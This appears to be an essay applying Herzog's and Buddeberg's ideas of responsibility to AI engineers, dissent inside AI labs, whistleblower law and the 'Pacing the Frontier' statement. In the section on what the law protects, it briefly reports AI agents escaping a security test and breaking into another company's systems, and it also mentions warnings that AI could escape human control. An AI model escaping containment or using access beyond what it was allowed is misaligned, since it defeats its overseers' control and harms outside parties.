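Herzog wrote about algorithms in *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), though in a footnote she sets aside, "for reasons of scope", the question of who is responsible for algorithmic systems. She asks what people lose when software makes decisions that they used to make together. She takes three ideas from Arendt: plurality, which means that people meet as equals and as distinct individuals; natality, their capacity to begin something new; and judgment, the assessment of a particular case by considering how others would see it. She argues that algorithms sort people into categories and project past patterns forward, and that those affected can't reason with them. She still considers algorithms useful where the goal is settled and the criteria for success are clear.

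The paper connects this with organizations through a familiar management problem, which is that employers can never fully control people who do complex work. Colleagues therefore keep some freedom to discuss their work, and they may question its goals. Herzog imagines a team of public officials who meet every day to share out cases. If software allocates the cases instead, the office saves time, but the officials lose a chance to ask whether they are pursuing the right aims. She expects such losses mostly in the middle and lower ranks, since executives are unlikely to automate their own meetings. She also warns that people may give up responsibility and go along with "what the computer said".

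Some of Herzog's premises are out of date. She describes AI as confined to single domains, but current models work across many, and a user can argue with one and get it to change its answer. Still, the model does not have to live with the decision as a colleague would. Losing the officials' meeting would matter even if the software allocated every case well.

The same concern applies to engineers when an AI system writes much of their code. Suppose Tomas had told an AI system to shrink the translation model and test the result, and it had used the news articles for the test. He would have made fewer decisions himself, but he would still have been the one who knew that the printer was for pharmacies. His responsibility would have shifted from writing the code to saying what it had to do and checking whether it did.

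According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a person who supervises an AI system's decisions would need to understand each decision and be able to weigh its moral and legal aspects, without time pressure. An engineer who has to approve several thousand lines of generated code by the evening does not meet these conditions. Her approval is then little evidence that the code is safe, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how much one person should approve.

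Such an engineer could also suffer a kind of epistemic injustice. An article on AIhub describes people who constantly correct automated systems but have no authority to fix the underlying faults. When they report an error, the company treats the report as training data rather than as a professional judgment. A reviewer who rejects the same dangerous shortcut every week is in a similar position if nobody asks her why it keeps recurring.

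### Responsibility shared by everyone

Unlike Herzog, who starts with the responsibility of people in particular roles, Buddeberg starts with that of the whole public. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares a responsibility to discover problems, debate them and make sure somebody is assigned to solve them. She also draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's "social connection model", which holds that everyone whose actions help sustain a structural injustice shares responsibility for overcoming it, to a degree that depends on their position and power. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not require proof that a particular person was at fault.

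Young developed her model for sweatshops, where she thought that searching for culprits excused too many people. They could plead ignorance, point to their employer or say that competition left them no choice. The engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews gave similar answers. Buddeberg applies the model to the people who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, often on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. A responsible engineer who asks only about her product's users could easily overlook these workers.

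When everyone shares a responsibility, in practice no one may act on it. Buddeberg replies that shared responsibility varies with power and that individuals remain responsible for their own acts. Even so, Tomas could not have learned from her account that he should test the labels, and the public could not have debated a flaw that only Noor had seen. Public debate is better suited to deciding whether pharmacies may hand out unchecked machine translations, which neither Noor nor Tomas has the standing to settle for patients. Buddeberg concedes that large technology companies increasingly control the platforms where these debates take place. If she is right, the public will depend even more on employees who know how the systems work.

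### Harm that informed colleagues dispute

Everyone agrees that the patient came to harm, but people who know AI well disagree about whether the catastrophes forecast for it will happen at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has warned for years that AI systems could escape human control. Griffin replies to such fears that "the fully sentient robot apocalypse is not nigh", and notes that chief executives have a financial interest in making very powerful AI sound close. That is a reason to distrust the executives, but it hardly explains the warnings from Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

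Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a catastrophe from her laboratory's next model at one in twenty, and an equally well-informed colleague puts it at one in a million. Both accept that they must not contribute to collective harm. It is hard to see what could justify the work if her estimate is right, but the norm hardly applies if his is. A third colleague may share her estimate and stay because he believes a less careful rival would otherwise build such a model first. Herzog wanted norms that almost nobody would reject, and these three people don't reject them. They disagree about facts and forecasts, and the norms can't settle that disagreement.

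Buddeberg offers a way to choose, the "heuristic of fear" of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that when a technology might threaten humanity's existence, people should give more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. She would use the law to slow AI development down. The rule gives the three engineers an answer, but fear can also speed development up. Buddeberg herself observes that each side's fear of the other seems to force everyone to develop military AI. Delaying a technology also harms people if it would have cured their diseases.

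A company also has to decide whether those who warn of harm must prove it or the company must prove its product safe. The intern with three bosses worked for a business that depended on users' engagement. His job was to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He said this was "like predicting the future", and he never saw evidence that strong. Nobody will be able to prove in time that an unprecedented disaster is coming, but a company that had to rule out every imaginable disaster could release nothing. The engineers could more sensibly agree before a test which results would stop the release and who would have the authority to stop it.

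Herzog's ideas help more with that sort of arrangement than with the forecast itself. Whatever the true probability, Herzog's account of respect requires the sceptical engineer to examine his colleague's reasons before he attributes her warning to temperament, and their manager to report both estimates without softening either. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* likewise recommends discussion among equals for matters whose status is uncertain. But a discussion inside the laboratory is likely to lean towards optimism, because many of those who fear the technology most will have refused to work there, and the people outside who would suffer the catastrophe would not take part. Engineers may know far more than these outsiders about the next model, but that gives engineers no special right to decide how much risk everyone else should run. They therefore have reason to make sure that outsiders learn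 of the disagreement, including the estimates least convenient for the company.

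## Dissent inside AI companies and the protection it needs

An engineer who tells outsiders about a risk her company plays down may lose her job over it, and almost anywhere in the United States her employer can dismiss her without giving a reason. In the last part of *Reclaiming the System*, Herzog turns from employees' obligations to the laws and institutions that would let them meet those obligations without ruining themselves.

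### Herzog's reforms

Herzog first proposes changes that would fit the existing economy. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that respecting people as moral equals requires ending employment at will and having fair procedures for dismissal. Someone who can lose her income on a supervisor's whim is hardly in a position to contradict him. A company could still dismiss people, but it would have to give a reason and defend it.

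This matters most when the two sides disagree about the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees draw a lesson from that. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the rule Herzog wants, OpenAI would have had to support its accusation before an independent party, which would also have helped the company if the accusation was true.

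Herzog also wants social insurance for employees who leave an organization for moral reasons. Without it, people with savings can follow their conscience more easily than people without savings. But an insurer would need a way to tell a moral reason from a quarrel with the boss. A simpler scheme would give a few months of support to anyone who resigns, whatever the reason, but it would cost more.

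Herzog argues for strong regulation that binds all competitors equally, because a firm that spends money to avoid harming people may otherwise lose customers to a firm that doesn't.

In the more ambitious final chapter, Herzog argues that owning goods does not justify "authority over employees". The owner of a lathe may decide who uses it, but needs a further justification for giving the operator orders. She thinks managers have that justification only if the corporation promotes the public good. She leaves the legal form of such a corporation open, but wants job rotation, a chance for all employees to assess the morality of what the organization does, and workplace democracy. Democracy at work would give employees some power against their managers, protect their rights and teach them about politics. It should also help uncover moral risks, since a warning like Henry's would be harder to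 dismiss if his colleagues had elected some of the people who ran the firm. In her essay for Oxford University Press, she suggests tax reductions for cooperatives and other companies that give employees more rights.

Herzog's later work changes her argument for workplace democracy more than the proposal itself. In *The Democratic Marketplace* (2025), she is mainly worried about political democracy, which she thinks cannot survive if people spend their working lives taking orders. She wants employees to have representatives at the top of the company as well as a say in their daily work. This gives her a second argument for workplace democracy, which is useful because the three basic norms alone may not justify it. The book also proposes a job guarantee at the minimum wage and shorter working hours. In an essay of the same year, *Time is Political*, she imagines a four-day week that leaves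 half a day for public work. In *Digital and democratic*, a 2021 interview with SocietyByte, she said that participation takes time and effort at first, and that a company can't go from hierarchy to self-organization in four weeks.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software, for what it called non-offensive purposes. In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles, which included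 a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Voice rarely achieves more than this. The employees had no vote and no legal right to a say in the contract, but Google depended on engineers whom its rivals would gladly have hired. Yet the promise was only company policy, which Google could change, and on 4 February 2025 it published a new version of its principles without the promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

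Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months and may well have kept the company out of some weapons work. Project Maven continued, though, because other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with it. When one company promises not to do a job, another often does it instead, which is a good reason to want rules for all competitors.

Workplace democracy might not have saved the pledge either. If Google had needed its employees' consent to drop it, the decision would have belonged to the employees of 2025, who had seen three years of war in Ukraine and might have decided differently from their predecessors.

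Regulation is difficult here because the government that would write the rules is also the customer. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist the same pressure. Herzog expects regulation to protect conscientious firms from less scrupulous competitors, but in this case the state was pressing a firm to drop a safeguard, and employees were among those defending it.

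Google's later treatment of protesters also shows why fair procedures matter. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said all had taken part in the disruption, while the organizers said some were bystanders. An employer may reasonably dismiss someone who occupies an office and refuses to leave, but a proper hearing would have established which employees had done so.

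### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take away vested equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and began releasing former employees from their promises.

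Even if OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, the threat gave people a strong reason to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly two million dollars. He kept it only because the company backed down under press coverage.

Kokotajlo's case complicates Herzog's preference for voice over exit. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he could then say things publicly that would probably have got a current employee fired. Leaving gave him more voice, which the agreement would have prevented. The law has to protect people who share knowledge the public needs, both while they are employed and after they leave.

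Social insurance would not have solved his problem, because no public scheme would replace two million dollars, and taxpayers would be right to object if one did. Banning companies from making earned pay conditional on silence would have helped him more, at no public cost. Insurance matters more for the ethics workers and data labellers who have little equity to lose. Foreign engineers may need a different kind of protection, since holders of the usual US visa for skilled workers generally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor after a job ends.

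In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they said, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public if those channels failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

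The signatories wanted much the same things that Herzog's transformational agent needs, but they asked companies to grant them voluntarily. What happened to Google's pledge suggests that such voluntary commitments would be fragile.

### What the law protects in December 2026

California has gone further than any other US state in passing protections specifically for AI employees. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. These updates go a small way toward addressing a problem that Herzog cares about, which is that organizations can receive a warning and then ignore it.

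The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and may not cover an engineer who notices a problem in another team's work. It protects a report only if it concerns a breach of the law itself or a catastrophic danger, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. It does not protect employees who go to the press.

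Herzog's norms apply long before anyone reaches that threshold. In the medicine label example, SB 53 would not protect Tomas, who shrank the translation model, if he refused to approve the printer, because his firm doesn't build frontier models and the printer endangered patients one at a time. Real incidents can also fall outside the law's protection. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who saw this coming and told the government, and conclude that the answer is unclear under current law. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York's general whistleblower law is an exception that also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

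The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they must be reporting a breach of the law, or have reasonable grounds to believe there is one. Reporting a lawful military contract would not qualify, but reporting a neglected danger sometimes will, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

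No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect them in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if no one had broken a law. Members of Congress were still fighting over other parts of the defence bill in mid-November, as Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. A separate bill, announced in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction.

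Even the Grassley proposal would give Herzog only part of what she wants. Whistleblower laws make exceptions to employment at will, and an employee has to show that one applies to her. These laws do little for someone who argues in a meeting against a lawful but harmful product, which is how most dissent begins, and they don't support someone who resigns because nobody listened. A general requirement to give a good reason for dismissal would also cover the argument in the meeting, whether or not it concerned a catastrophe.

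### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed within a day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

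It would be odd to call this dissent, because employees who signed the statement were for the most part agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him the same day (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

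The pattern of signatures fits this reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. By that count, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. Mowshowitz also noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, so the figures don't prove that employees waited for permission. Still, in a copy of the list that a user called akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. Some may just value their privacy, but nearly a quarter preferred not to put their names to a view that two of their employers had publicly endorsed.

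Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote, under his own name, that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which is closer to dissent. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the shared text was "softpedaling". The vague wording probably won more signatures and the companies' approval, but it left out what many signatories feared most.

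Herzog wants employees to use their position to prevent collective harm, which doesn't require them to oppose their employers. A public statement by people who know the technology can prevent such harm whether or not their employers agree with it. The statement gave outsiders evidence of what insiders believed. That the companies endorsed it only means that it can't show how safe real dissent would be.

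The statement is better evidence for Herzog's claim about common rules. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Two laboratories might both prefer that both be careful, yet each may expect to lose customers and staff if it alone is careful. Conscience inside one laboratory can't remove that problem. The usual objection that regulation overrides what firms would choose is much weaker when many employees and several chief executives say they want a rule for everyone.

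But a common rule has to apply to all the competitors, and some of them are abroad. Amodei himself wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. There is also a risk that everyone waits for somebody else to act. In July the employees asked Washington to step in. In September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to coordinate among themselves.

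### What the critics get right

The Notre Dame reviewer complains that Herzog hardly engages with people who would reject her proposals. These include public choice theorists, economists who assume that politicians and companies pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets. They warn of rent seeking, in which firms use regulation to win profits that they could not earn by competing. For example, a large company can easily afford a ten-million-dollar licence fee that would put a start-up out of business.

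"Pacing the Frontier" is an awkward case for Herzog in this respect, since one of the companies the rules would bind helped write the request for them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is unfair if the companies are right that slowing down on their own would achieve nothing, but his suspicion is reasonable, and it supports protecting dissenters. An employee who can safely tell legislators that a proposed safety test is easy for her company and useless for the public is one of the few checks on a rule her company helped draft.

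The reviewer also says the book lacks a discussion of efficiency. Job protection can reduce employment. The economists David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found in 2006 that when US state courts recognized one exception to employment at will, employment in those states fell by roughly one per cent. Herzog's later book answers this objection more fully. It cites a Norwegian study by Barth and colleagues that associated stronger unions with higher productivity, and German research by Scholz and Vitols in which companies with employees on their boards did better on social and environmental measures. But both countries have long experience of such arrangements, and the leaders of an AI laboratory who expect a rival's model next month may feel they lack the time that Herzog admits participation takes. Workplace democracy in AI companies may therefore first require common rules that slow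 the race between them.

The hardest objection comes from the reviewer, who thinks that people who prefer a decent hierarchy might also want a contract to settle what each side owes. Some defenders of markets add that workers who can easily leave need no vote, because a bad employer will lose them. Herzog answers objections from workers' consent and owners' property rights in a later chapter, *Democratizing work* (2025).

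AI researchers are almost the ideal case for the market view, since rival companies compete to hire them. OpenAI's agreements show that even they can lose a lot of money by leaving. A defender of contracts could fairly reply that the remedy is a better contract, with honest terms from the start and no power to take back earned pay, and that this is a much smaller change than workplace democracy. That reply is convincing where the employees' own interests are concerned, but a better contract does less for everybody else. The people whom a drone or a runaway AI system might hurt aren't parties to it, and an engineer's freedom to move to a competitor doesn't protect them.

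Those people would not have a vote in a democratic workplace either. A vote would also leave some employees on the losing side. Some Google engineers presumably thought they had a duty to help their country's armed forces, and a binding vote in 2018 could have taken that work away from them. Protecting an employee who objects, by contrast, forces nothing on colleagues who disagree with her. People who accept Herzog's three norms but like workplace hierarchy therefore have good reason to support her proposed reforms of dismissal, even if they reject her call for workplace democracy.
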